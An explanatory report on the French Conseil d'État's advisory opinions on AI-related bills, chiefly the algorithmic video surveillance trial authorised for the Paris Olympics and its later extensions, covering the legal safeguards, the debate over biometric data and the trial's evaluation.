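# The Conseil d'État's advisory opinions on French bills concerning artificial intelligence

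## What the Conseil d'État's opinions on bills are

The Conseil d'État is the French Government's legal adviser and the country's highest administrative court, which decides disputes between citizens and the state. As adviser, it examines every bill the Government plans to submit to Parliament and gives a written opinion (*avis*) on it. Since 2022, some of those bills have dealt with artificial intelligence. One authorised software to analyse camera images in real time at the Paris Olympics, and others adapt French law to the AI Act, the European Union's regulation of June 2024. In 2026, the Senate sent the Conseil a bill on AI and copyright. The Conseil's opinions do not bind the Government or Parliament, but ministers seldom ignore a legal objection in them.

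The Conseil constitutionnel, despite its similar name, is a separate court. It decides whether a law that Parliament has passed conforms to the Constitution, and it can strike out articles that do not. The Conseil d'État gives its opinion before the law is passed and can only warn that an article may be unconstitutional. Later, if someone in an administrative lawsuit argues that a law in force violates the Constitution, the Conseil d'État decides whether the question is serious enough to send to the Conseil constitutionnel.

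The Conseil d'État described its working methods in its answers to the *Questionnaire de l’ACA en vue du séminaire 2025 de La Haye*, a survey by ACA-Europe, the association of the EU's supreme administrative courts. The Conseil had 237 members at the time. Its litigation section hears cases, five consultative sections examine draft texts, and a sixth administrative section writes studies. In 2023 the Conseil dealt with 922 texts and questions, of which 71 were Government bills and two were members' bills. Most of the rest were decrees.

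### The path of a Government bill

Under Article 39 of the Constitution, the Council of Ministers may adopt a bill only after the Conseil d'État has given its opinion. The ministry finishes its draft and consults the other bodies the law requires, such as the CNIL, France's data protection authority. It then refers the bill to the Conseil with an explanatory memorandum and an impact study, which must set out the bill's aims, the alternatives to legislating, the fit with European law and the expected costs. The referral should come at least four weeks before the Council of Ministers meets, but governments often allow less time.

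One of the five consultative sections assigns the bill to a rapporteur, the member who does the detailed work. The rapporteur questions the civil servants who represent the ministries and looks up the relevant case law. Companies, unions and associations may send in written arguments unless the Government's representatives object. The section debates the rapporteur's report, and the main difficulties go to the general assembly, the highest advisory formation, chaired by the Conseil's vice-president. Urgent bills can go to a smaller permanent commission instead. Texts that went to the general assembly in 2023 took 27 days on average.

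A minister who wants to alter a bill substantially while the Conseil d'État is examining it must send a corrected referral (*saisine rectificative*). The Conseil d'État's *Avis sur un projet de loi portant simplification des normes* (2026), on rules for local authorities, lists four such referrals for a bill of 39 articles. The last arrived on 9 April 2026, the day the general assembly met, which seems to have left too little time to study the changes unless they were trivial.

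A smaller bill, on the civil service, had a smoother review. According to the Conseil d'État's *Avis sur un projet de loi portant diverses mesures urgentes de sécurisation* (2026), the Conseil d'État received it on 15 January 2026, the Government corrected it once, on 12 February, and the administration section examined it on 10 and 17 February. The Sénat's *Projet de loi portant diverses mesures urgentes de sécurisation du droit* (2026) shows that the Prime Minister signed the decree presenting it to Parliament on 25 February. The bill went from referral to Parliament, by way of the Council of Ministers, in just under six weeks.

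### What the Conseil examines

The Conseil first checks whether a bill complies with the Constitution, including the rights and freedoms it protects, and with international and European law. It also checks that Parliament would use its powers in full and not leave to a decree what the Constitution reserves for statute. This matters a good deal for a surveillance bill, because the statute itself must contain the basic guarantees for civil liberties. When a bill adapts French law to a European text, the rapporteur asks the ministry for tables matching the two, which show where the French version goes further than the European text requires.

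The Conseil also checks for ambiguous drafting and judges whether the impact study is complete, including the method behind its figures. It considers what it calls administrative expediency, such as whether the timetable is realistic or whether the administration has the means to do what the bill requires. It leaves the political aim to politicians, so long as that aim breaches no higher principle. The boundary is not a clean one, because deciding whether an intrusion on privacy is proportionate requires weighing it against the aim.

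Besides commenting on a Government bill, the Conseil may rewrite it and take out provisions it considers unlawful. The Government can then keep its own draft or take the Conseil's, but it may not adopt a third version that differs from both, since the Conseil would not have seen it and the consultation would be void. In a 2015 speech, Jean-Marc Sauvé, then vice-president of the Conseil, said governments almost always follow its opinions on legality and less often those on expediency. The Conseil told ACA-Europe much the same, but it also said it keeps no statistics, so the "very high" rate it reports is an impression.

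In at least one clear case, the government and Parliament did not heed a warning from the Conseil d'État, and the resulting provision was struck down. In April 2012 the Conseil d'État advised against creating an offence of habitually consulting jihadist websites, which it considered a disproportionate restriction on freedom of opinion and communication. That bill lapsed, but Parliament created a very similar offence in June 2016, and the Conseil constitutionnel struck it down in February 2017. The Conseil d'État chose this example itself, so the case is weak evidence of how often the two bodies agree.

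### Members' bills and later amendments

Members of Parliament can also propose laws, but the Conseil d'État had no role in their bills until 2008. Since the constitutional revision of that year, the fifth paragraph of Article 39 has allowed the president of either chamber to send it a member's bill before the committee stage. The bill's author has five clear days to object. Authors who agree may submit observations and attend the Conseil's sittings, where they can speak but not vote. The Conseil sets out the legal difficulties and, where it can, ways to resolve them. It does not write an alternative version, because the text is already public.

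Few members' bills are referred to the Conseil d'État. Florent Boudié, who chairs the National Assembly's law committee, counted 38 referrals by the Assembly's presidents between August 2009 and March 2026, a little over two a year (Boudié (2026), *Rapport sur la proposition de loi organique visant à transmettre au Parlement*). His count excludes the Senate's referrals. The Senate's bill on AI and copyright is one of the few members' bills that have been referred.

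Amendments are the larger gap, because once a bill is in Parliament, deputies, senators and ministers can all change it without going back to the Conseil. In May 2026 three deputies, Molac, Huwart and Warsmann, tried to narrow this gap slightly by proposing in *Amendement N° CL1* (2026) that Parliament should receive any opinion the Conseil had given on a Government amendment. The law committee rejected the proposal. Boudié argued that it would encroach on the constitutional right of amendment. He added that no referral procedure existed for amendments, so a government wanting advice on one instead puts a legal question to the Conseil under a general power to consult it on administrative difficulties.

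A circular from the Prime Minister of 7 July 2026 set up a procedure for optional consultation of the Conseil d'État on amendments that the Government is planning, as the law professor Philippe Blachèr explains (Blachèr (2026), in *Le Conseil d’État s’invite dans la fabrique de la loi*). His example is a bill on compensation for damage in public places. The Senate added a power to seize welfare benefits from people present where offences took place. The Conseil had never examined this power, and the interior minister announced that he would consult it on the Government's own amendments in reply. An opinion on an AI bill therefore covers the text as the Government or the member of Parliament drafted it, and the law that Parliament passes may contain articles the Conseil never saw.

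### From secrecy to publication

For most of its history, the Conseil advised in private. The Second Republic made an exception in 1849, but it did not last. Secrecy was otherwise customary until 1978, when Parliament wrote it into the law on access to administrative documents. Opinions leaked anyway. Philippe Gosselin, who was a deputy before opinions were made public, recalled in committee that members used to secretly pass round the best pages of an opinion.

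On 20 January 2015, just after the opinion on a major economic bill leaked, President François Hollande announced that opinions on Government bills would become public. Since then the Government has published each opinion when it files the bill in Parliament, except for opinions on budget and social security financing bills, on treaties, and on bills that ratify ordinances (measures that the Government takes in Parliament's domain with Parliament's permission). The Conseil's rewritten version of a bill stays secret.

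Before 2015, Boudié told the committee, the Conseil returned the bill with its corrections and at most a very short note. It now explains its reasoning, as in the numbered paragraphs of its opinions on AI, largely because it knows that the opinions will be published.

All of this depends on the Government's goodwill, and a later government could stop doing it. In March 2026 Boudié tabled two bills to prevent that. The first, an organic bill (one that fills in details of the Constitution), would require the Government to send Parliament the Conseil's opinion with every bill except those on treaties. The second would require publication of opinions on members' bills that come up for debate. A week later the president of the National Assembly referred both bills to the Conseil for its opinion.

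The Conseil d'État's *Avis sur une proposition de loi organique visant à transmettre au Parlement* (2026), which the general assembly adopted on 2 April, found no constitutional obstacle to compulsory publication of the Conseil's opinions on bills. It relied first on the third paragraph of Article 39, under which an organic law sets the conditions for presenting bills to Parliament. Parliament had rejected compulsory publication during the 2008 revision, but nobody in those debates had claimed that it needed a constitutional amendment. The Conseil also saw no breach of the separation of powers, because publication would come only when the Government files a bill, and until then ministers remain free to change the text or drop it. Statute protects the secrecy of the Government's deliberations, but the Conseil constitutionnel has never given that secrecy constitutional rank. The Conseil d'État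 suggested one substantial improvement, which was to publish opinions on members' bills before the committee stage, while they can still be useful.

The law committee took up that suggestion and adopted both bills on 13 May 2026. Boudié hoped that the Government would put them on the agenda of the full Assembly. The full Assembly does not appear to have voted on them, so publication remains a practice that the Government can revoke.

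Opponents of more disclosure made a serious argument in committee. Thomas Ménagé of the Rassemblement national compared the Conseil to a lawyer, who will not speak frankly to a client if the advice goes straight to the press. Jean-Luc Warsmann had made a similar point in 2008, fearing that the Conseil would give its real recommendations only in conversation, but he co-signed the 2026 amendment for more disclosure. Eleven years of published opinions give little sign that the Conseil has become less frank, although outsiders cannot know what rapporteurs now tell ministries orally. Confidentiality also has drawbacks. Léa Balage El Mariky, an ecologist deputy, recalled that in 2023 the Government refused to give senators the Conseil's note on an amending social security financing bill. A deputy posted it on social media after the law was in force.

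### Adviser and judge

A law on algorithmic surveillance leaves much of the detail to decrees. The Conseil d'État advises on the most important of these. Anyone with standing who wants one annulled must bring the case before the Conseil's own litigation section, so the same institution helps to write the decrees and decides whether they are lawful.

Bérenger Cernon, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, made this objection in the May 2026 debate. He cited the European Court of Human Rights' maxim that justice must also be seen to be done, and pointed to people who move back and forth between the Conseil and the senior civil service. A week earlier, the Government had named Marc Guillaume, the prefect of the Paris region, as the Conseil's vice-president. Cernon's group wanted a stricter separation between the Conseil's two functions, though not necessarily to split the institution in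 two.

The Conseil's answer is that members who took part in deliberating an opinion on a decree may not judge a challenge to that decree. The rule goes back to a law of 1872, and the Government wrote it into the code of administrative justice in 2008. A claimant can ask for the names of those who deliberated on the opinion. The judges cannot see the advisory file or an unpublished opinion, and the advisers cannot see the litigation section's working papers.

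These rules do protect against individual members reviewing their own work, but they do less to stop the Conseil as an institution from reviewing its own. Members may hold posts in a consultative section and the litigation section at the same time, and the general assembly in its ordinary formation includes ten members of the litigation section. Boudié was right to reply that the litigation section itself never advises on bills, but some of its judges do. The Conseil also told ACA-Europe that the bar applies to successive roles on the same text. A bill and the decree made under it are two texts, so that wording does not make clear whether a member who deliberated on an AI bill must stand aside when the decree comes to court.

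### The 2022 study and the opinions on AI

In March 2022, before the first surveillance bill arrived, the Conseil delivered a study that the Prime Minister had requested on the state's use of AI, *Intelligence artificielle et action publique*. Because it was not reviewing a bill, the Conseil was free to recommend policy, and it urged the administration to use more AI, under seven principles. One of these is human primacy, which in the surveillance opinions means that a system runs only under the continuous supervision of its operators. The study also proposed making the CNIL the national supervisor of AI systems. The Conseil cited the study nine months later in its opinion on the Olympic Games bill.

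The Conseil d'État had already reviewed two bills that each had an article on algorithms, the data protection bill of 2017 and the bioethics bill of 2019, so the list starts with them.

- **December 2017:** data protection bill, which widened the cases in which an administration may decide an individual's case by algorithm alone.
- **July 2019:** bioethics bill, with an article on doctors' use of algorithms that process mass data.
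- **December 2022:** Paris Olympics bill, which authorised a trial of algorithmic video surveillance.
- **Spring 2023:** the bill that became the SREN law of 21 May 2024, on securing and regulating digital space.
- **After June 2024:** EU adaptation bills (known as DDADUE), as the vehicle for fitting French law to the AI Act.
- **2025:** bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps, with an extension of the Paris surveillance trial.
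- **2026:** Senate member's bill on AI and copyright.
- **2 April 2026:** the two members' bills on publishing the Conseil's opinions, which do not concern AI.

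## The 2022 opinion on algorithmic video surveillance at the Paris Olympics

The Government referred the Olympic Games bill to the Conseil d'État on 22 November 2022 and corrected its text three times in the next sixteen days. On 15 December the general assembly adopted opinion no. 406383, the Conseil d'État's *Avis sur un projet de loi relatif aux jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2022). Much of the opinion deals with other matters, such as doping tests and body scanners. The Conseil saw no constitutional or treaty objection to a trial of algorithmic video surveillance, once the text included the safeguards the Conseil had added.

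The Government wanted software to analyse surveillance images because there were too many cameras for control rooms to watch. In 2020 the Paris police prefecture's camera plan relied on 3,762 cameras of its own and 37,800 belonging to others, according to the bill's impact study, as reproduced in the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire, Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023). The software would run on images from fixed cameras and from cameras on aircraft such as drones. It would detect objects (a weapon, a suspicious package, a vehicle), people in areas normally closed to them, and crowd movements such as a dangerous concentration or people pushing against the flow.

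The software would send an alert to a trained agent, who would look at the image and decide whether to send someone to check, call for help or open an exit. The users would be the police and gendarmerie, fire and rescue services, municipal police, and the security staff of the SNCF (the national railway) and the RATP (the Paris transport operator). The measure covered any sporting, recreational or cultural event at serious risk, not only the Games named in the bill's title.

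### Why the Government needed a law

France's rules on public cameras dated from 1995 and no longer fitted EU data protection law. Images of identifiable people were already personal data, but because the rules were outdated, the Conseil asked for an explicit statement that camera systems process personal data. Parliament included one in Article 9 of the *Loi no 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023* (2023). None of these rules dealt specifically with software that interprets the images.

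The Conseil d'État held that only Parliament could fill that gap. Nobody in France had used AI in this way to keep order, and the software could affect privacy, freedom of movement, and the freedoms of opinion and demonstration exercised at these events. The basic guarantees therefore had to be in the statute. Because the system was so new, the Conseil also let the bill include detailed rules that would normally belong in a decree.

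The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) held that algorithmic analysis of surveillance footage requires special guarantees. The software does not change how cameras collect images, but by analysing them systematically it greatly increases the number and precision of the facts that the police can extract. An officer watching many screens misses most of what happens on them. This reasoning answers the objection that the software only speeds up the viewing of images the police already hold lawfully, a point on which the Conseil d'État's opinion has little.

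Data protection law supports the same conclusion. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can object to the processing of their data. *Caméras augmentées sur la voie publique* (2024), by the CNIL, stresses that they must be able to do so at any time, which is hard to arrange for people walking past a camera. The CNIL also concludes from the 2023 law that using these cameras outside its scope requires another law.

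In December 2022, the Conseil d'État drew on the European Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 for what became the AI Act, because neither France nor the EU yet had a statute on AI. The Conseil's own 2022 study had advised the authorities to draw on the proposal if they legislated before the EU did. The proposal provided a list of technical requirements, but it was not binding, so the bill could not be found unlawful for departing from it. When deputies later complained that a neighbouring article departed from draft European rules, the Conseil constitutionnel replied that it does not review laws against treaties and that the rules were in any case still unfinished.

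### The limits already in the bill

The bill was already fairly strict when it reached the Conseil d'État, which noted, as the CNIL had done, that the text closely confined the software. The main limits were these:

- The software may run only for sporting, recreational or cultural events whose size or circumstances expose them particularly to terrorism or serious harm to people. This excludes everyday street policing. It also excludes events where only property is at risk, as the Conseil constitutionnel later pointed out.
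- It may not use biometric data or facial recognition. The police cannot use it to put a name to a face or to find a known person in a crowd.
- It may not connect automatically to other files of personal data, so the police cannot run the images against a list of wanted people.
- It may look only for events that the Government has fixed in advance. An open-ended search for anything unusual is out.
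- It may produce an alert and nothing else, and no individual decision or prosecution may rest on the alert alone. The software cannot lock a gate or order an arrest.

These limits specify in detail what the software may do but include little about how well it must perform. For example, the opinion sets no maximum rate of false alarms. An operator who receives hundreds of alerts in an evening may start confirming them without much thought, and the ban on automated decisions would then protect people less than it appears to.

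### What the Conseil added

The Conseil's most important addition was human primacy, which requires operators to supervise the software continuously. This overlaps with the alerts-only rule, but it also forbids a police service from leaving the software running with nobody at the screens, which the alerts-only rule would allow.

The Conseil d'État also proposed requirements for building the software, whether the State writes it, commissions it or buys it:

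- Developers must choose training data with care. The data must be adequate, relevant and fair, and developers must guard against bias.
- The software must automatically record events in its operation, so that someone can later trace how it worked.
- It must have a mechanism for stopping it immediately.
- It must pass through testing and validation before anyone puts it into service.
- An outside supplier must offer guarantees of competence and of staying in business.

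Most of this list resembles the duties that the Commission's 2021 proposal set for "high-risk" AI systems, including data quality, logging and human oversight. The Conseil left out a risk-management system, one of the proposal's central duties, and the Senate added it during the debates.

The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif aux jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques de 2024* (2022) is the text that the Government filed on 22 December, a week after the opinion. It already contains human primacy and the development requirements, so a reader who starts from it would credit the Government with all of them, including those that came from the Conseil.

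### Three stages, and a concert

The Conseil also clarified the order in which the authorities must act. For example, the interior ministry might want software that detects crowd surges, and the police in Lyon might want to use it at a stadium concert.

The ministry must first obtain a decree, which the Government issues after consulting the CNIL. The decree lists crowd surges among the events to detect and specifies the types of gathering covered, the services that may use the software and the conditions for authorising their staff. An impact assessment accompanies the decree. For crowd surges, the expected benefit would be earlier warning of a crush, and the risks would include false alarms and the analysis of thousands of people who have done nothing wrong.

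The ministry then writes the software, hires a company to do so or buys a product, and has it tested. Under the filed bill, the test must take place in conditions similar to real use and end in a validation report. A state authority then attests that the software meets the requirements and must publish this attestation before any service can receive the software. The Conseil read the bill as allowing only the State to initiate the development or purchase of software. Lyon's municipal police, for example, could ask to use the ministry's software, perhaps for a fee, but could not commission their own.

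Finally, the police apply to the prefect, the State's representative in the department (in Paris, the prefect of police). In a published order, the prefect names the concert and the authority responsible for the data, explains why the risk justifies the software, and sets out the area covered, how the public will be informed, and a duration of at most one month. The prefect can renew the order only if the conditions still hold.

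For example, the software might alert an operator that part of a crowd is pushing towards the stage. The operator checks the image, then has an exit opened and sends help if people are being crushed, or dismisses the alert if they are dancing. The bill as filed also required the responsible authority to keep a register of what it did after each alert.

The Conseil d'État observed that each stage ends in an administrative decision open to challenge in court. For a concert, the useful remedy is an urgent application, because an ordinary case would probably end months after the event. The Conseil constitutionnel noted that the urgent-applications judge can suspend a prefect's order. The attestation is harder to challenge. The filed bill made suppliers give the State full technical documentation but did not require anyone to publish it, so an outsider would have little evidence to support a case.

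### From the opinion to the law and the decree

Parliament kept almost everything the Conseil had proposed on the software itself. The bill's Article 7 became Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023.

| The Conseil's proposal | Article 10 of the law |
|---|---|
| Human primacy | Kept: the software remains permanently under its operators' control |
| Care over training data and bias | Kept |
| Automatic logging | Kept |
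| A mechanism for immediate stopping | Kept in looser words: the State must specify how operators can interrupt the software at any time |
| Testing and validation before use | Kept, with a test in conditions similar to real use |
| Guarantees from outside suppliers | Kept, with full technical documentation |

On its own initiative, Parliament also replaced the bill's references to an "artificial intelligence system" with "algorithmic processing", a broader term. It required the prefect to check that using the software is proportionate. The Senate added human-control measures and a risk-management system to prevent and correct bias or misuse. Vuilletet (2023), rapporteur in the Assemblée nationale, agreed with the addition in *Amendement no CL454* but proposed dropping the reference to misuse. The final law covers both bias and misuse.

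One change went in the other direction. The filed bill let developers train the software on camera footage only during the normal retention period. *Contribution extérieure* (Piédallu, Dujardin and colleagues, 2023) quotes the enacted text, which lets the State select a sample of footage and use it for up to twelve months after recording. Software trained on too few crowds will make more mistakes, and may make them unevenly across groups, but training it on more crowds means keeping images of more people for longer. In its opinion, the Conseil d'État asked for good training data but did not say how long the State could keep it.

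The law still did not list the events that the software could detect. A deputy's amendment cited the CNIL's remark of 8 December 2022 that "predetermined events" could cover many different cases. Deputies who challenged the law argued that Parliament had left too much to the Government. The Conseil constitutionnel disagreed, but it required the Government to choose only events that, in the setting where they occur, can indicate terrorism or serious danger to people. The courts would review whether the Government had met this requirement.

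The Government made its choice in decree 2023-828 of 28 August 2023, which the Assemblée nationale records as one of the measures applying Article 10. The decree lists eight events:

- abandoned objects
- the presence or use of weapons
- a person or vehicle going against the normal direction of traffic
- a person or vehicle entering or standing in a forbidden or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
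- crowd movements
- excessive crowd density
- the outbreak of fire

Most of these correspond to the examples that the Government had given the Conseil. The decree adds fires and falls, which both clearly concern safety. The list is also narrower than what the industry sells. Piédallu and colleagues cite the marketing of one French supplier, Evitech, whose "suspicious" behaviours include frequent stops, crouching and staying too long in one place, none of which is on the list. The organisations had also feared that software would flag people lying down, many of them homeless. The decree requires a fall, which partly addresses this concern if the software can distinguish a person who has fallen from one who is lying down.

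The Conseil constitutionnel upheld Article 10 with a single binding reservation. Article 10 provided that the prefect "may" end an authorisation once the conditions for it no longer exist, and the court read this as a duty to end it immediately. In the Lyon example, the prefect would have to end an order that still had two weeks to run after the concert. The Conseil d'État had not commented on that power, although in January 2022 the Conseil constitutionnel had struck down a scheme for municipal police drones, partly because the prefect had no power to end an authorisation at any time.

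### Does software that analyses bodies use biometric data?

The Conseil's reasoning relies heavily on the ban on biometric data, which is also the part it tested least. In its opinion, the Conseil treats it as settled that the software neither collects nor uses such data. Yet software that detects someone walking the wrong way has to analyse how a human body moves. Whether that involves biometric data depends on the definition. EU law defines biometric data as data that result from the technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm that person's unique identification.

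Five organisations, among them the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, disputed the premise in a submission to the Conseil constitutionnel of 19 April 2023. They argued that nobody can keep bodily data out of the calculation. They say a single high-definition image has more than two million pixels, far too many for a person to choose which features matter, so developers use deep learning, in which the program finds useful features for itself. These features may include gait, clothing or skin colour. Engineers can correct a wrong result, such as a mistaken report that someone is running, but they cannot see how the program reached it.

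Their legal argument concerns the word "identification". They rely on guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. On their reading, unique identification means establishing that one is dealing with the same, single person, even without knowing that person's name. Software that picks out one body on a screen so that an officer can act on that person would therefore perform unique identification, and the law's assurance to the contrary would be "technically and legally false".

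The deputies who brought the case also argued that detecting some events necessarily involves biometric data. Privacy International and the deputy Philippe Latombe also submitted outside contributions, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's list (2023).

The Conseil constitutionnel repeated the definition, including the condition of unique identification, and told the Government to make sure that software could detect each event in the decree without biometric data or facial recognition. It did not decide the technical question itself. In its commentary, it describes this instruction as drawing the Government's attention to the need for that check. This instruction is weaker than the reservation on ending authorisations, which the court expressly made a condition of upholding the article.

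The organisations' technical argument seems right, but it proves less than they claim. A program that relies on skin colour to detect "suspicious" people would be seriously discriminatory without necessarily being able to tell one person from another. The rules on training data and bias address that danger of discrimination. For most of the eight events, the software does not need to distinguish individuals. It can detect a fire without analysing anybody and estimate crowd density by counting heads.

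Their legal argument is stronger where software follows a person over time. Evitech also advertises software that counts the appearances of the same silhouette on successive cameras. To do this, the software must recognise the silhouette as the same one, which looks much like unique identification even if nobody learns the person's name. None of the eight events requires tracking across cameras. Detecting someone who moves against the flow may require following a figure for a few seconds on one camera, which is a closer case. On balance, the Conseil's premise can hold for the decree's list, but only if developers build the software narrowly.

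Even then, the ban protects people only from recognition, not from analysis. The organisations cited a February 2023 judgment in which the German Constitutional Court treated the use of software to extract new information from existing data as a fresh interference with rights. The Conseil constitutionnel accepted much the same idea when it required special guarantees for the analysis of images already collected, but it found the French guarantees sufficient.

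One of those guarantees, the State's attestation of conformity, was incomplete in the bill that the Sénat received. It covered the development requirements, such as training data and testing, but not the ban on biometric data, which stood in a separate paragraph. An official could therefore certify the software without certifying that it used no biometric data. That check was left to the CNIL and to anyone prepared to go to court.

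## Trials and their extension after the Paris Games

The 2023 law authorised algorithmic video surveillance only as a trial (*expérimentation*). In French law, a trial is a measure that Parliament or the Government adopts for a limited time and purpose, so that they can evaluate it before deciding whether to keep it. Article 37-1 of the Constitution has allowed such measures since 2003. Unlike a permanent measure, a trial lapses on its end date unless the legislator acts, so in principle those who want to keep it must justify doing so.

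A trial may also temporarily treat people unequally, for example by applying a rule only in some towns. But the Conseil constitutionnel held in 2004 that a trial may not set aside other constitutional rights. The State therefore still had to protect privacy, even if it called the surveillance a trial.

In its December 2022 opinion, the Conseil d'État classed eleven of the Olympic bill's articles as permanent and eight, including two trials, as applying only to the 2024 Games. The second category was already too narrow for algorithmic surveillance, which the bill did not limit to the Games.

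### What the Conseil asked for in 2022

In point 4 of the opinion, the Conseil repeated advice from its 2019 study of trials. It recommended that the impact study explain why a trial would be held, who would steer it, what its objectives were, which indicators would be used to judge it, and how the authorities would inform the public and the staff concerned. A decree would add the detail. Fixing the indicators in advance stops a ministry from later picking whichever results look best. For crowd surges, one indicator might be the share of alerts that operators confirmed.

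In point 27, the Conseil wanted the evaluation to be objective and multidisciplinary, to cover risks as well as benefits, and to involve the public and the staff. The report would go to Parliament and the CNIL. A decree would set its content, and the Government would have to consult the CNIL and the Conseil before issuing the decree.

The opinion gives two end dates for the trial. In point 24 the trial runs until 31 December 2024, and in point 27 the Conseil proposes moving the end to June 2025, but in point 22 the Government's plan already ends on 30 June 2025. Probably the draft ended in December, the Government accepted the later date, and the Conseil updated point 22 but not point 24. The Paralympics closed on 8 September 2024, so a December deadline would have left less than four months to draw lessons from the Games. Parliament set the end date at 31 March 2025.

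### What the evaluation found

The Government set the rules for the evaluation in a decree of 11 October 2023. A committee, which deputies call the Vigouroux committee, delivered its report in January 2025, and the authorities published it immediately, as the law required.

The trial extended beyond Olympic venues. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) lists Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain football matches among the events where officials judged the risk serious enough, and names Wintics and Videtics among the companies that won the contracts. The organisation takes the list of events as proof that officials interpret "risk" very loosely. That seems unfair for the concerts and matches, since the attackers of November 2015 struck a concert hall and the Stade de France, though an awards ceremony is a less obvious choice.

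According to the summary in the Conseil d'État's *Avis sur un projet de loi relatif à l'organisation des jeux Olympiques* (2025), the committee found that the software's usefulness to the police varied across the eight events on the decree's list. It produced nothing operators could use for some events and brought a real benefit for others. The Conseil did not name the events in either group. It also gave no figures for correct and false alerts, which is a serious omission because someone who reads only the opinion cannot tell whether operators dealt with one false alert for every correct one or with twenty.

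The committee also concluded that the trial had infringed no public freedom, either in its design or in its use. This counts in the trial's favour, although the trial was short and closely limited by law. The committee raised several possible changes to the rules without recommending any, and left politicians to decide whether to keep the technology.

In a blunter passage of the same report, the committee wrote that the trial in no way allowed a general judgement on whether AI is worth using in video surveillance. The Commission nationale consultative des droits de l'homme (CNCDH), France's national human rights institution, quotes the passage in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des grands événements* (2025), an opinion it adopted unanimously on 14 October 2025.

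Deputies and senators carried out their own reviews. The deputies Martineau and Peu reported on 19 March 2025, twelve days before the trial was due to end. The CNCDH says that the committee, the deputies and the senators all agreed that the software had not contributed significantly to the security of the Games. Both chambers nevertheless considered the security operation a success, which suggests that the very large police presence was mainly responsible. Both also wanted to extend the trial to learn more about how effective the software was.

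The CNCDH drew the opposite conclusion from the same reports and asked Parliament not to prolong the trial, at least in its 2023 form. It argued that automatic analysis makes surveillance of public space more systematic and intense, that software looking for "abnormal" behaviour makes any departure from the norm suspicious, and that people lose the anonymity they expect in the street. This criticism applies to only part of the decree's list, because falling over or being near a fire doesn't break a social norm, although standing in a "sensitive" area might. The CNCDH accepted that the State could test the software for detecting fires or protecting critical infrastructure, where it saw little effect on freedoms.

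### Two attempts to extend the trial

Parliament first tried to extend the trial through an amendment that became Article 15 of a bill on security in public transport. The Conseil constitutionnel struck the article down on 24 April 2025, in decision 2025-878 DC. Article 45 of the Constitution requires an amendment at first reading to have at least an indirect link with the bill under discussion. Although SNCF and RATP security staff were among the software's authorised users, the court found no such link, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a submission on a later law.

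The court's objection was purely procedural, so the Government could put the same measure in a more suitable bill. It used the bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps, which it had sent to the Conseil d'État on 17 April 2025. As a result, the extension went before the Conseil, which does not normally examine amendments.

The Government proposed to reopen the trial until 31 December 2027 under the same rules, with a new evaluation report by 30 September 2027. In opinion no. 409542, which it adopted in two sittings on 7 and 13 May 2025, the Conseil accepted this and asked for no changes. It gave three main reasons:

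- The Conseil had already approved the scheme, and the Conseil constitutionnel had upheld it with a reservation that required no change to the text.
- The AI Act, adopted since the first trial began, made no difference, because the provisions already complied with it. The Conseil stated this in one sentence, without comparing the two texts.
- The committee had found flaws in the software, and developers needed time to improve it. At the end of the new period, the authorities could decide whether to abandon the technology or make it permanent.

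The Conseil relied directly on the evaluation, but it used the software's poor results as a reason to give it more time. That is reasonable if better training can correct the errors, but much less so if they come from something training cannot change, such as badly placed cameras. The Conseil did not discuss which kind of error the committee had found.

The Conseil d'État criticised the impact study for giving too little information, on many articles, about how the Paris measures had worked. It cited advertising, reserved traffic lanes and the powers of the organising committee as examples. For surveillance, it did not repeat its 2022 request for objectives and indicators, so it approved a second trial without asking what result would count as success.

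In the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, a deputy who had held hearings on the bill defended the extension. She said that time had run short in 2024, giving algorithmic surveillance as her first example, and that an early start would give the police and their suppliers longer to prepare for 2030. Parliament adopted the bill on 5 February 2026, ten months after the first trial had expired.

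### The RIPOST law

On 12 February 2026, a week after that vote, the Government sent the Conseil another bill to extend the trial further. The bill is known as RIPOST, a French acronym for immediate responses to disturbances of public order, security and tranquillity. The text the Conseil examined included the provisions on algorithmic surveillance, so this extension was not a late amendment.

The Conseil d'État's *Avis sur un projet de loi renforçant la sécurité du quotidien* (no. 410608, 19 March 2026) concerns a bill to move the end date to 31 December 2030 and widen the list of places where the software could run. Before the bill, the police could use it only at places hosting an event, so they had to stop when the event was over. The bill added buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed, permanently or because of exceptional circumstances, to terrorism or serious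 harm to people, along with their surroundings. The interior minister would list the sites in an order.

The Conseil accepted the later date mainly because of the 2030 Games, but also considered that a longer trial would allow a better evaluation, since the wider scope would introduce new parameters. It considered that serious risk still defined which places the trial could cover. It adopted one condition from a CNIL opinion of 12 March 2026, which is that for a site not permanently at risk, the minister must justify each addition in detail and may not simply refer to a general category such as "shopping centres".

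The new sites include places where people worship, demonstrate or express opinions. The Conseil found no constitutional or treaty obstacle, because the bill did not allow facial recognition or any purpose other than detecting predetermined dangers in real time, and the other safeguards remained in place.

The Conseil had no new evidence about the software because Parliament had only just voted to reopen the trial. It repeated its May 2025 account of the January 2025 evaluation almost word for word, including a mistake that dated the December 2022 opinion to 2023.

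The Conseil opened the same opinion with a general warning that governments justify restrictive security measures by exceptional circumstances or terrorism, then make them permanent or extend them in stages to other threats. It called for a review of all these measures together and offered to help. It stressed that whether a restriction is constitutional depends partly on its combined effect with other measures that serve the same aim. Algorithmic surveillance is a clear example of extension in stages, but the Conseil did not consider this combined effect when it examined the articles on algorithmic surveillance.

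The Conseil was stricter about another part of the bill, a nationwide power to search homes for weapons on mere suspicion. Parliament had allowed similar searches in Mayotte, a French department in the Indian Ocean, and the Conseil rejected the wider power partly because the impact study did not show a comparable risk elsewhere. The gentler treatment of the surveillance articles may be justified because a home search is far more intrusive than software analysing a camera image, and because a trial is meant to collect missing evidence, but the Conseil did not mention these differences.

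### From the bill to Article 50

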